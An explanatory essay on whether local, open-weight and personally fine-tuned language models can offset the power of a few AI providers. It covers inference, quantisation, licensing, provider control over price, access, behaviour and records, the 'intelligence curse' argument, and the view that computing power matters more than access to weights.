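# Local and personal AI models as a counterweight to centralised control

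## What local, open-weight and personal models are

A local AI model is a language model that runs on hardware its user owns and controls, such as a laptop, a desktop with a good graphics card or sometimes a phone. Most people instead type into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a company's computers in a data centre receive the text and send back an answer. That company sets the price, decides who may use the model, changes how it behaves and keeps a record of what people asked.

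Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, which offers an alternative to AI concentrated in a few companies. Stanley (2025), in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, counted more than 1.9 million free models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. People who dislike this concentration hope that such models, run at home and tuned to their owners, can offset it. Whether they can is disputed, and part of the dispute is about terminology. "Local", "open" and "personal" describe different properties, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

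### From weights to words

Physically, a language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. Some people have such a file on their computer without having asked for it, because Google's Chrome browser downloads weights.bin, which holds a small Google model called Gemini Nano. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff drew attention to the file, and Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed that it was there, taking up a little over 4 gigabytes in a folder that macOS normally hides.

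A language model uses its weights to continue a text, such as Stanley's example "That movie was really". The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies and adds these with the weights through many layers. This produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. In Stanley's illustration, "amazing" has a 30% chance of coming next, "terrible" 28% and "disappointing" 3%. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. This process is called inference, and a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

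In training, which comes before inference, the developer runs the same kind of calculation over an enormous body of text and, after each batch of guesses, adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that came next more probable. Training a leading model takes a data centre, but anyone with the weights file, the program and a machine with enough memory can run it.

Memory often limits which models people can run at home, and the usual remedy is quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-gigabyte file can hold one billion weights at 32 bits each, four billion at 8 bits, or eight billion at 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the weights less precise. A weight of 0.73128 might be rounded to 0.73, and after billions of such roundings the model might give the word "amazing" a probability of 29% instead of 30%. According to Stanley, going from 32 bits to 8 often does surprisingly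 little harm.

Developers have other ways to make models more efficient. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gets the larger model's next-token probabilities, such as 30%, 28% and 3%, directly instead of having to learn them from huge amounts of text. Some models also use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but doesn't save much memory, since the next token may need a different 37 billion. Data centres can also use batching, which processes many people's requests together so that the weights are read once for the whole group. A single user at home mostly lacks this advantage.

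Suppose the user is a harsh film critic. She downloads a model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on twenty years of her own reviews. Wherever she wrote "disappointing", training adjusts the weights to make that word more likely, so its chance of finishing the sentence might rise from 3% to 25%. She can also leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small additional set of weights that works on top of them. Either method gives her a personal model, meaning one adapted to her knowledge, style and aims, whether she does the work on her own computer or on a rented server.

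### Open weights and open source

The critic could download her model because it was open-weight, a term many people take to mean open-source. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes the two: open weights are trained weights that anyone may download and run, while open source also includes the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says people should be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system, and argues that weights alone are not enough for that.

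The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is less strict about data than its critics suppose. According to the organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, as long as it describes the data in detail. Few prominent models meet even this standard. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and three others passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires.

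An auditor who wants to know where a model's biases came from has a strong need for that recipe. The critic needs it less, since she can run and fine-tune the model without it. The licence affects her more directly. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss use the similar Apache 2.0. Other licences carry conditions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell inference once their revenue passes $20 million, which affects hosting firms rather than home users. Google's terms for Gemma versions 1 to 3 let the company restrict use remotely, though it would probably struggle to enforce that on a disconnected laptop. Gemma 4 has an Apache licence instead. Lambert points out that courts have tested little of this.

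### Four questions inside "local AI"

The term "local AI" conflates four questions: who may download a model's weights, whose machine runs the model, whose data and aims it is tuned to, and who decides when it changes.

Models are often open, local or personal without being all three. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but a person who uses it through a hosting company still sends every question to someone else's server. Gemini Nano runs on the user's own device, but Google chooses the model. A provider can fine-tune a closed model, one whose weights it never releases, on a customer's letters, which makes it personal but neither open nor local. People tend to forget to ask who controls updates. An open-weight model kept on a user's own disk stays the same until the user replaces it, even if its developer goes out of business.

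### The four powers of a provider

Centralised control of AI means that a few companies have power over price, access, behaviour and records for the models most people use.

On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices, charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output tokens. Mozilla records this as the first such rise for an open model. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, customers who object can look for another company that runs them, whereas customers of a closed model have to buy from its developer or the developer's partners.

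**Access.** OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, brought it back after some paying users objected, and retired it again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some people, but said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people. It also said that their feedback had shaped the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's paid API.

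Governments sometimes share this power. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that OpenAI had at first limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 vetted partners and released it widely only after the US Commerce Department cleared it.

**Behaviour.** A month later OpenAI changed a version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept the name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes more focused answers, less formatting, and correction when agreeing would not help the user. Many users probably liked the change, but OpenAI made the decision. The company will retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), less than six months after its wide release. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports fans of the model calling its replacement inferior.

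Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post review that found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. That figure surely misses many investigations, since police need not present in court everything they collect. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger and flags them to human reviewers, who report a user to the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. Police and government agencies also ask OpenAI for user data, and between July and December 2025 it handed over material from more than 80 accounts. That is a tiny share of its user base, but several times the number a year earlier.

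In December 2026 a US federal judge overrode OpenAI's objections and ordered the release, with most redactions lifted, of ChatGPT conversations connected with a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). With a local model, no company holds a copy of the conversations, but police with a warrant can still search the owner's laptop. A defence lawyer in the Post's article also complains that most people hand over their phones when officers ask.

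### Who holds which power

The powers fall differently in five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Price | Access | Behaviour | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, hosted | Provider | Provider, sometimes with a government | Provider; the user chooses among its settings | Provider |
| Open-weight model, hosted | Each host; the user can change hosts | Each host, within the licence | Developer trains it; host picks the version and settings | Host |
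| Open-weight model, local | No charge per use; owner pays for hardware and electricity | Owner, within the licence | Developer at first, then owner | Owner |
| Phone maker's built-in model | Maker, as part of the phone's price | Maker, which decides which devices get it | Maker, through system updates | Owner's phone, unless an app or the system sends them elsewhere |
| Personal fine-tune | Owner if it runs at home; provider if hosted | Owner at home; provider if hosted, which can retire the underlying model | The person, within the limits of the underlying model | Owner at home; provider if hosted |

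The built-in phone model is the easiest arrangement to misunderstand. Apple includes a language model with its recent phones and computers and has opened it to developers of other apps (Apple, 2025). The model runs on the device, and requests can stay there, which improves privacy.

Owners have little control over the model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, "the model changes when a person updates" the operating system, as happened with iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and again with iOS 27. The February release also adjusted the guardrails, which block some requests, so that they would stop fewer harmless ones. Apple tells developers to record the old version's output and compare it with the new version's, in case their apps behave differently. Developers apparently cannot stay with the version they tested, as Natasha the Robot's *Introduction to Apple's FoundationModels*, a programmer's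 newsletter, found no way to request a particular release. An owner who prefers the old model can put off the whole system update, but then goes without its security fixes.

Fine-tuning the built-in model has become harder too. Apple used to let developers train adapters for it, although each adapter worked with only one version of the model and developers needed Apple's permission to ship one in an app. In the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, someone asked when the tools for the next version would appear and was told, "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27."

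The same phone can still run other models, including open-weight ones, and since June 2026 Apple's software has let apps plug them in. Google told TechBriefly (2026) that Chrome users have been able to switch off and delete Gemini Nano since February 2026. That option is worth having, but users cannot keep an old version of the model or decide what the next one will be like.

### Leverage and the outside option

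Leverage is a person's power to get better terms from a provider, an employer or a trading partner. It comes mainly from their outside option, which is whatever they can fall back on if the bargain fails.

Suppose the film critic gets $100 worth of help a month from a hosted model. If she has no alternative, the provider can charge her almost $100 before she leaves. Now suppose she also has a local model that is worse, but still worth $70 a month to her after she has paid for the machine and the electricity. She will leave if the subscription costs more than $30, because the local model is then the better deal. Having that alternative lowers the most she will pay from $100 to $30, even if she never uses it. For this to affect the price, however, the provider has to know that enough of its customers are in her position, since it sets one price for all of them.

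OpenAI had never released GPT-4o's weights, so users who loved the model could not keep it and had only poor alternatives. Some began building substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

Writers disagree about how much local models can do for people in that position. Some hold that owning a model gives individuals real leverage. Others reply that computing power matters more than access to weights, or that people would gain more from guaranteed access to hosted models and competition among the hosts. Some also argue for leaving the strongest models with a few providers under public supervision. Much of the disagreement is about facts: what a home computer can run and at what cost, how far local models trail the frontier (the most capable models available at a given date), and what it takes to make a model personal. It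 is also about who will keep releasing weights, whether enough people will want to run them, and how much having their own model improves the terms people can get.

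## The case that owning a model gives individuals leverage

The fullest argument that people should own their AI comes from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about what happens to ordinary people once machines can do their work. Drago and Laine think that people's leverage over employers and governments comes mostly from being useful, and that people will lose it unless they control some of the AI that replaces them.

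### Why states and firms invest in people

A government that depends on taxes from wages gets richer when its citizens do, so it has a selfish reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. A software company that needs scarce programmers pays them well and gives them free meals and laundry. Drago and Laine acknowledge one other reason for powerful organisations to look after people: people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. But they mainly emphasise the economic reason.

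Oil states show what can happen when that reason is missing. Economists call the pattern a resource curse: countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with varied economies. A ruler who sells oil abroad doesn't need to tax an educated population to pay his army. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both are autocracies, and both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Equatorial Guinea's ruling circle kept the money, and most people there still live in abject poverty.

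AI could make every government like an oil state's, less dependent on taxing its people's wages. A company that bought its analysts laptops in the 2000s still needed the analysts, because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English. Drago and Laine imagine a system in 2030 that does a junior analyst's work better than the analyst, for $10,000 a year. In their scenario, the company first stops hiring juniors, then lays off staff, starting with junior employees and moving up towards management. Governments collect less from wages and more from the companies that make or use AI. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. As AI's share of revenue approaches those of oil, governments have less financial reason to educate people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. They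 expect it to be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and clerks.

The comparison of oil states supports a weaker claim than this. Oman had the same kind of income and the same kind of ruler as Equatorial Guinea, yet it cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how threatened the rulers felt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen. A state that no longer has an economic reason to care for its people can evidently keep caring for them if they have political power over it.

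Drago and Laine accept this, and count good government as one of two ways to break the curse. But they doubt that many countries can copy Norway, or that revolt would frighten a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They think a universal basic income would leave people dependent on the goodwill of whoever paid it. The second way is to keep as many people as possible producing something of value, as an oil state does when it diversifies its economy. Personal models are part of this second approach.

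### What they would build

For the short term, *The Intelligence Curse* proposes building AI that makes people better at their work instead of replacing them. One of its proposals is to make fine-tuning easy enough for individuals and small businesses to build their own knowledge, taste and judgement into their models. A good mechanic who can diagnose ten cars a day might be able to advise on a hundred with a model tuned to the way she works.

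She would also need to control her data. If any model can analyse repair records cheaply, the records become more valuable than the analysis. Her thirty years of notes are worth a lot while only she has them, but they lose much of that value once she gives them to a provider that serves every other garage in town. Drago and Laine suggest using open models instead of the big companies' services, keeping useful data off the public internet, and setting up markets where people can sell data without permanently giving up their advantage.

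They hope for "a GPU in every home", meaning a chip that runs AI models well. They concede that such chips are expensive and that data centres can run models more cheaply by batching requests. In the meantime, they suggest confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a machine in a data centre and verify that its operator can't read what runs on it.

Cheap open-weight models matter because companies can afford AI systems that individuals can't. Suppose an AI system that can replace a $60,000 employee costs $20,000 a year. The employer saves $40,000 by buying it, but the employee can't afford it, even though she might have used it to set up on her own. If an open-weight model does the same job for $1,000, she can afford to use it, and closed providers have to lower their prices or lose customers. Drago and Laine had reason to worry about the $20,000 case, since OpenAI was reportedly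 planning to charge up to $20,000 a month for its most advanced systems.

Drago and Laine's long-term proposal is an economy of agents, AI systems that each act for one person. The mechanic's agent would use her judgement to diagnose cars all over the country, and she would earn the fees, which the state would tax like wages. They also want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that every chain of ownership ends with a human.

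A model running at home is only one part of this. A hosted fine-tune could capture the mechanic's judgement and earn her fees just as well, until the host raised its price or retired the underlying model. Large companies can also acquire tools that help people. Drago and Laine's example of AI that keeps a human in charge was Cursor, a coding tool that was then the fastest-growing AI start-up. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, has since bought it and renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

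### What a central model doesn't know

The mechanic's model is worth owning only if it contains something that a more capable central model lacks. *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek for a reason to think it would. In 1945 Hayek argued that a central planner could never run an economy well, because the facts the planner needs are spread across millions of people. Each person holds only a few of these facts, which are often contradictory and soon out of date, and markets work because people can act on what they know.

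In Drago and Laine's example, a corporation with superhuman intelligence could miss the demand for a coffee shop on a particular street, while someone who lives there keeps hearing the neighbours wish for one. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without writing it down and often couldn't write it down if they tried. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, and tend towards a bland average of it. To collect the rest, a central system would need cameras and microphones everywhere. People would resist that surveillance, and it would greatly help any dictator who took control of it. Drago and Laine admit that AI will make central planning easier. They think local knowledge will still be hard enough to gather centrally that people can put it into their own models first.

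In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) start from the same essay by Hayek and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model a business, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes. If she owns the shop and its ovens, that effort also raises what she could earn by leaving the chain, which gives her more reason to make it. As long as nobody else can acquire her knowledge, the business does better when she owns the shop and ovens.

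AI changes this by turning her knowledge into something headquarters can hold. Sales data, recorded conversations and video can reveal a good deal of what she knows about her customers. Headquarters can then own both the ovens and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive a condition under which that is certain to be better overall:

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain alone. If α is one fifth, central ownership is better once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. With many cafés, the required gain also depends on the share of them that headquarters can track. If it can track only half, the required gain doubles. AI lets headquarters track more cafés, which lowers the required gain.

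In the 1980s, long before language models, the founders of Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that set when each shop mixed dough, which varieties it baked and when it handed out free samples, leaving managers to carry out the plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think people will keep an advantage in handling rare situations, using physical skills and reading faces, and that laws may require humans to make some decisions. But they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

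In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to the local manager. A café chain's headquarters knows about marketing, supply chains and forecasting, and much of that knowledge is tacit too. If AI makes it available to anyone, the manager of a café may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing new products. His argument depends on wide access to capable AI and on competition among its suppliers, which open models would increase. It doesn't require the manager to own a model, since she could do her forecasting with a hosted one.

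A drawback of Drago and Laine's remedy is that fine-tuning a model on tacit knowledge turns that knowledge into a file, which anyone can copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the same process, except that in Drago and Laine's version the manager is supposed to keep the result. Her employer might require her to hand it over as a condition of the job, just as many employers already own what their staff write at work.

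### A model that others can reach only through its owner

Colin Raffel, who runs a machine-learning research lab, makes a narrower version of the argument in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*. The essay is dated 3 June 2025, probably a slip for 2026, since it discusses Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and links to a blog post from April 2026. Raffel worries that when a company replaces a worker with AI, the worker's pay goes to the AI provider. He would like people to move to local open-weight models, which would give them more control and spread the demand for electricity.

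But he doubts that this alone would save anyone's job. Suppose a magazine pays the film critic from the previous section $500 a review, and a free model can write a passable one for a few cents. Having that model on her laptop doesn't help her, because the magazine can download it too. A company that can hand work cheaply to an AI has no obvious reason to keep a person who merely has access to the same AI.

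Raffel therefore proposes user-specific models. A "Colin model" would reproduce his voice and tastes well enough to work as he would, and other people could use it only by working with him. If the critic had such a model and readers wanted her opinion in particular, the magazine would still have to work with her, and she could review fifty films a month instead of five. Her value would rise because the model was scarce, whereas open-weight models help hold down prices because they are widely available. Raffel recognises that this requires some way to stop people stealing such models.

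Theft may not even be necessary, because the magazine has twenty years of her reviews in its archive and could, copyright permitting, train an imitation, though it is uncertain how good that would be. In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2026) finds that current chatbots still imitate him badly, in some ways worse than GPT-3 did in 2020, even though he has published millions of words that AI companies could train on. He blames the training that gives every chatbot the same helpful personality. That is one writer's impression, and a company that deliberately set out to copy him might do much better than a general chatbot. A model trained on private notes, drafts and daily corrections would be harder to copy than one trained on published work, so Raffel's proposal depends as much on control of data as on fine-tuning.

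Raffel may have lost confidence in the idea. In his newsletter *Updates, April 2026*, he mentions an unpublished post on small models as a response to economic upheaval from AI, and says that after talking to better-informed people he questions "virtually all of the rationale" in it. He doesn't name the post, but this essay fits the description. He published it anyway, with a note at the top asking readers to tell him where he is wrong.

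Drago and Laine had a commercial interest as well as a theoretical one. Their essay on Hayek ends by announcing a plan to tune models to individuals. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). The company has since become part of the AI developer Thinking Machines.

### How far the personal computer is a guide

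People who favour personal models often point to the personal computer. Early computers were mainframes owned by large institutions, and other people used them through terminals on the institution's terms. Then computers became cheap enough for individuals to own. Drago and Laine say that without this change, computers would have kept concentrating power in large companies and bureaucracies. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) argues that today's AI is in its mainframe phase, and that small models and better chips are starting to move it onto phones and laptops.

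Some of this comparison holds up well. A person typing into ChatGPT is in much the same position as someone at a terminal, while a person with a downloaded model can experiment without asking permission, as early PC owners did. Ahn also expects a variety of models to make society more resilient. If every investment firm used the same central model, they might all make the same mistake on the same day. Using differently trained models would make that less likely.

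Ahn concedes that core capabilities will still come from central training. A PC owner could write new software on the machine, but the owner of a local model can't train its successor there and has to wait for a company to release one. PC owners also depended on a few suppliers of chips and operating systems, so the difference is one of degree. Still, models improve so quickly that an owner cut off from new releases would soon fall far behind. Much of what Ahn calls personal AI could also run on a phone's built-in model, which the phone's maker controls.

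The history of the PC is also less encouraging than the analogy implies. Cheap computing helped the independent café owner with her accounts, but it helped the chains more. Mrs. Fields installed its system in the 1980s, and from 1987 Walmart connected its shops by satellite to a headquarters that decided what each would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007, while computers were spreading to ordinary homes and offices.

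The largest difference, which Drago and Laine point out themselves, is that a computer made its user more productive and was useless without one, while the AI they fear works better when nobody interrupts it. They write that this makes it more like coal or oil than the computer. They use the PC as an example of what people could choose to build, and the history of the internet supports them on that point. According to Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), telecom and computing companies had every incentive to close the network, but it stayed open because particular engineers designed protocols that anyone could use. Konwinski, however, wants a large public research effort in AI rather than a model in every home.

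### How long the advantage might last

Drago and Laine say that making people more productive is a temporary fix. In April 2025, they thought people would stay useful for at least a few years, partly because the trend at the time suggested AI would take almost seven years to reliably complete software tasks that take a person a month. That trend was already fast, and models now often finish tasks that take a skilled programmer a day or more. They want the extra years to give voters time to react and to let more people acquire a share of the AI economy while their work still earns money.

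Gwern explains why the period might be short. If a person has to review a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole job can go at most ten times faster, because the review takes as long as before. A rival who removes the reviewer has no such limit. One programmer checking ten AI agents can't compete for long with ten thousand agents that need no checking. Gwern, who has founded a start-up to build personal models, proposes that the model learn its owner's values well enough that it rarely has to ask. The owner would decide what is worth doing, like the board of a company. That removes most of the delay, but the owner is then no longer selling work, and customers would need some other reason to choose her agent over a cheaper one with no owner to pay.

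The advantage would be uneven even while it lasts. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will let more people reach the top of their fields but also widen the gap between the best and everyone else. If one critic's model can review every film, editors may want only the three or four best critics. Drago and Laine hope governments would still educate everyone to find the exceptional few, and accept that redistribution would become more important.

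Drago and Laine leave open whether a little more intelligence brings a little more advantage or a lot more, and they know of no general argument either way. Cheap models may give everyone capable AI, but rich companies can always buy something better. In a race to make a discovery or a trade, the slightly faster competitor may take everything. In other cases extra intelligence helps little, because success depends on having a particular piece of information or because the system is too chaotic to predict.

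Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, suspects that for many uses the returns from better models are already falling. He compares language models to airliners, which got faster for decades and then stopped because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the cost. Similarly, a model doesn't need to be able to solve open problems in mathematics to provide a taco recipe. This favours local models wherever people just want a job done. It is less reassuring for a mechanic whose agent bids against a large company's agent for the same customers, since a model that was good enough last year can lose to a better one.

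## The case that computing power matters more than access to weights

The mechanic's agent could also lose to a large company running enough copies of a model no better than hers. Copying a weights file costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips and electricity, and a few companies have far more of both than anyone else. Giving everyone the weights would leave that inequality in place.

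Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued in August 2026 that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulations, mainly because of scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers put more computing power and data into them. He wrote that open weights "do help some" but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift power somewhat towards whoever has the most chips, which he thought meant roughly the leading AI developers and maybe the hardware suppliers. He was replying on X to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised Anthropic for what he saw as a plan to let only itself and the US government decide who can use very powerful AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

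This argument leaves room for open weights to spread some power. Downloading a model frees its owner from one company's prices and rules, but it doesn't provide the chips needed to run the model.

Amodei has money at stake because Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models of similar quality would push its prices down. Its revenue had reached a reported rate of $65 billion a year. His opponents have interests too. In July, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a joint letter asking the US government to leave open weights unrestricted, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Google rent them out. If Amodei is right about where open weights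 shift power, some of that power would go to the companies that signed the letter.

### Who has the chips

Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects computing power to become much more concentrated. In the podcast interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), he estimated that about a third of the capacity coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and forecast that the two will have most of the world's capacity by 2028. He thinks they will outbid everyone else. Capacity costs around $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. A university or small hosting company that can earn only $20 million from the same chips will lose the bidding.

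This is a forecast, and it assumes that demand for the two companies' models keeps growing. Epoch AI, a research group, says most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI now, even though OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. Amodei may therefore overstate how much of the world's hardware the leading developers hold. But that doesn't help the mechanic much, since most of the remaining chips are in other companies' data centres.

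### One copy against 100,000

Suppose the mechanic and a national chain of garages download the same open-weight model. She runs one copy on a computer in her office, and the chain runs 100,000 in a data centre, where batching makes each copy cheaper to run. The weights are identical, so each of the chain's copies is no more capable than hers. How much the extra copies help depends on the task.

Running many copies of a model helps greatly with searching. If one copy takes a minute to check an advertisement for used parts, a mechanic running a single copy needs 694 days to check a million, while a repair chain running 100,000 copies needs ten minutes. The chain can therefore buy the bargains before the mechanic finds them.

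Copies also help when success is rare. If each attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the problem is to design a cheaper replacement for an expensive part, and one attempt in 10,000 works, the mechanic's single attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, while the chain's 100,000 attempts have a 99.995% chance of producing at least one design that works. For an easy problem, where half of all attempts work, she reaches 97% after five tries, and the chain's extra copies add almost nothing. The chain also needs a quick way to tell which attempts worked. Its model can suggest 100,000 explanations for a strange noise in an engine, but somebody still has to open the engine to find out which is right.

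Research often has steps that can't be split up, such as waiting for a test engine to wear out. If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence, n copies can speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s at 1%, 100,000 copies finish the project only about 100 times faster than one copy. This is the same limit as in Gwern's example of the human reviewer. But the limit applies to each project separately, so the chain can use its spare copies to run other projects at the same time.

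With more copies of a model, a company can try to persuade more people. At twenty minutes per conversation, one copy can talk to 72 people a day and 100,000 copies can talk to 7.2 million. The chain could also try different arguments on different drivers and keep the ones that work. It gains much less by sending a hundred copies to the same driver, who has limited patience and may trust the mechanic more.

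Trading is different because the available profit is limited. More copies can watch more markets, but if a share is underpriced by $1,000 in total, the first buyer gains $1,000, however many copies were looking. The chain's profits might grow far less than 100,000-fold and still leave nothing for a slower trader.

Many everyday tasks hardly benefit from running extra copies of a model. One copy can do the mechanic's tax return, translate a manual or answer a customer's email, and she needs each done only once. For this kind of work she can be nearly as well off as the chain. Her disadvantage is greatest where she competes directly with the chain, or where making a huge number of attempts produces something valuable.

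Because the weights are open, she could also rent more copies from a hosting company for an afternoon without a developer's permission. But at $2 an hour each, 100,000 copies would cost her $200,000 an hour.

The gap between home users and large operators won't necessarily narrow over time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By those figures, each unit of hardware could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Someone who kept the same home computer could have gained at most that 1.8-fold improvement, because the rest of the growth came from buying more chips.

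### When everyone has an AI representative

The same imbalance matters for whole societies. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine hoped that each person would have an AI agent acting for them. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that such AI representatives would be enough. His doubts build on a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it.

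Kulveit and colleagues examine how people influence the economy, the state and culture. People do so deliberately by voting, boycotting or going on strike, but these systems also serve people because they depend on them to function. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly make what people want. As AI replaces workers, people will account for a smaller share of spending, and companies will have less reason to serve them.

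Their account of the state resembles Drago and Laine's, including the comparison with oil states. They add culture, which has always needed people to sustain it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep writing and spreading one that harms people. They also argue that failures in one area spread to others. For example, companies that profit from AI can lobby the state for looser rules. A basic income, which Drago and Laine also distrusted, would ease the economic problem by giving the state more power over people.

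The outcome might be comfortable for a while. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

This argument rests on incentives and historical analogies, and Norway fits it as poorly as it fits Drago and Laine's version. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, local models might catch up in quality, but companies could still run more copies.

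In a separate argument about representatives, Kulveit generously assumes that everyone has one and that it faithfully pursues its owner's interests. He then asks whether companies and governments have them too. If they don't, individuals gain power at the expense of companies and governments, but it would be strange for AI companies to build representatives for everybody except themselves. If they do, the representatives will differ in strength, because a company can spend far more on computing power than a person can.

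Kulveit thinks unequal access to AI would be worse for individuals than rich companies' existing ability to hire better lawyers. When someone sues a large company today, both sides rely on human brains, and the company's best lawyer may be no cleverer than hers. There is no similar limit on how much stronger a company's AI model could be than her cheap one. Companies are also held back at present because their knowledge is scattered among thousands of employees, who misunderstand each other and wait for decisions from above. Replacing those employees with AI could remove much of this handicap. Individuals have less to gain in this way, because a person's brain is already good at acting for one person.

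Even if a law required all representatives to be equally capable, companies could still have more of them, and theirs could work together more easily. If the chain offered independent mechanics 10% less for the repairs it sends them, the mechanics would do best if they all refused, but each would be tempted to accept while the others held out. The chain's 100,000 agents have one employer and can share everything they know, while the mechanics' agents have thousands of owners who want different things.

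This last point is the easiest to answer, because AI representatives could be much better than people at forming alliances. The mechanics' agents could quickly negotiate an agreement that takes effect only once 80% of the mechanics have signed, so nobody has to refuse alone. That would help against a company whose agents are equally strong, but less against one whose agents are much stronger. The size of the weaker side's disadvantage is partly an empirical question, and experiments with bargaining models, discussed later, have begun to measure it.

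Kulveit expects personal representatives to help somewhat, and he and his colleagues recommend developing them, as does the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. But Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state that actively tries to keep power in its citizens' hands. The state could, for instance, pay for every citizen to have an equally powerful representative, though citizens would then depend on the state to keep the representatives equal.

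### Unreleased models and better methods

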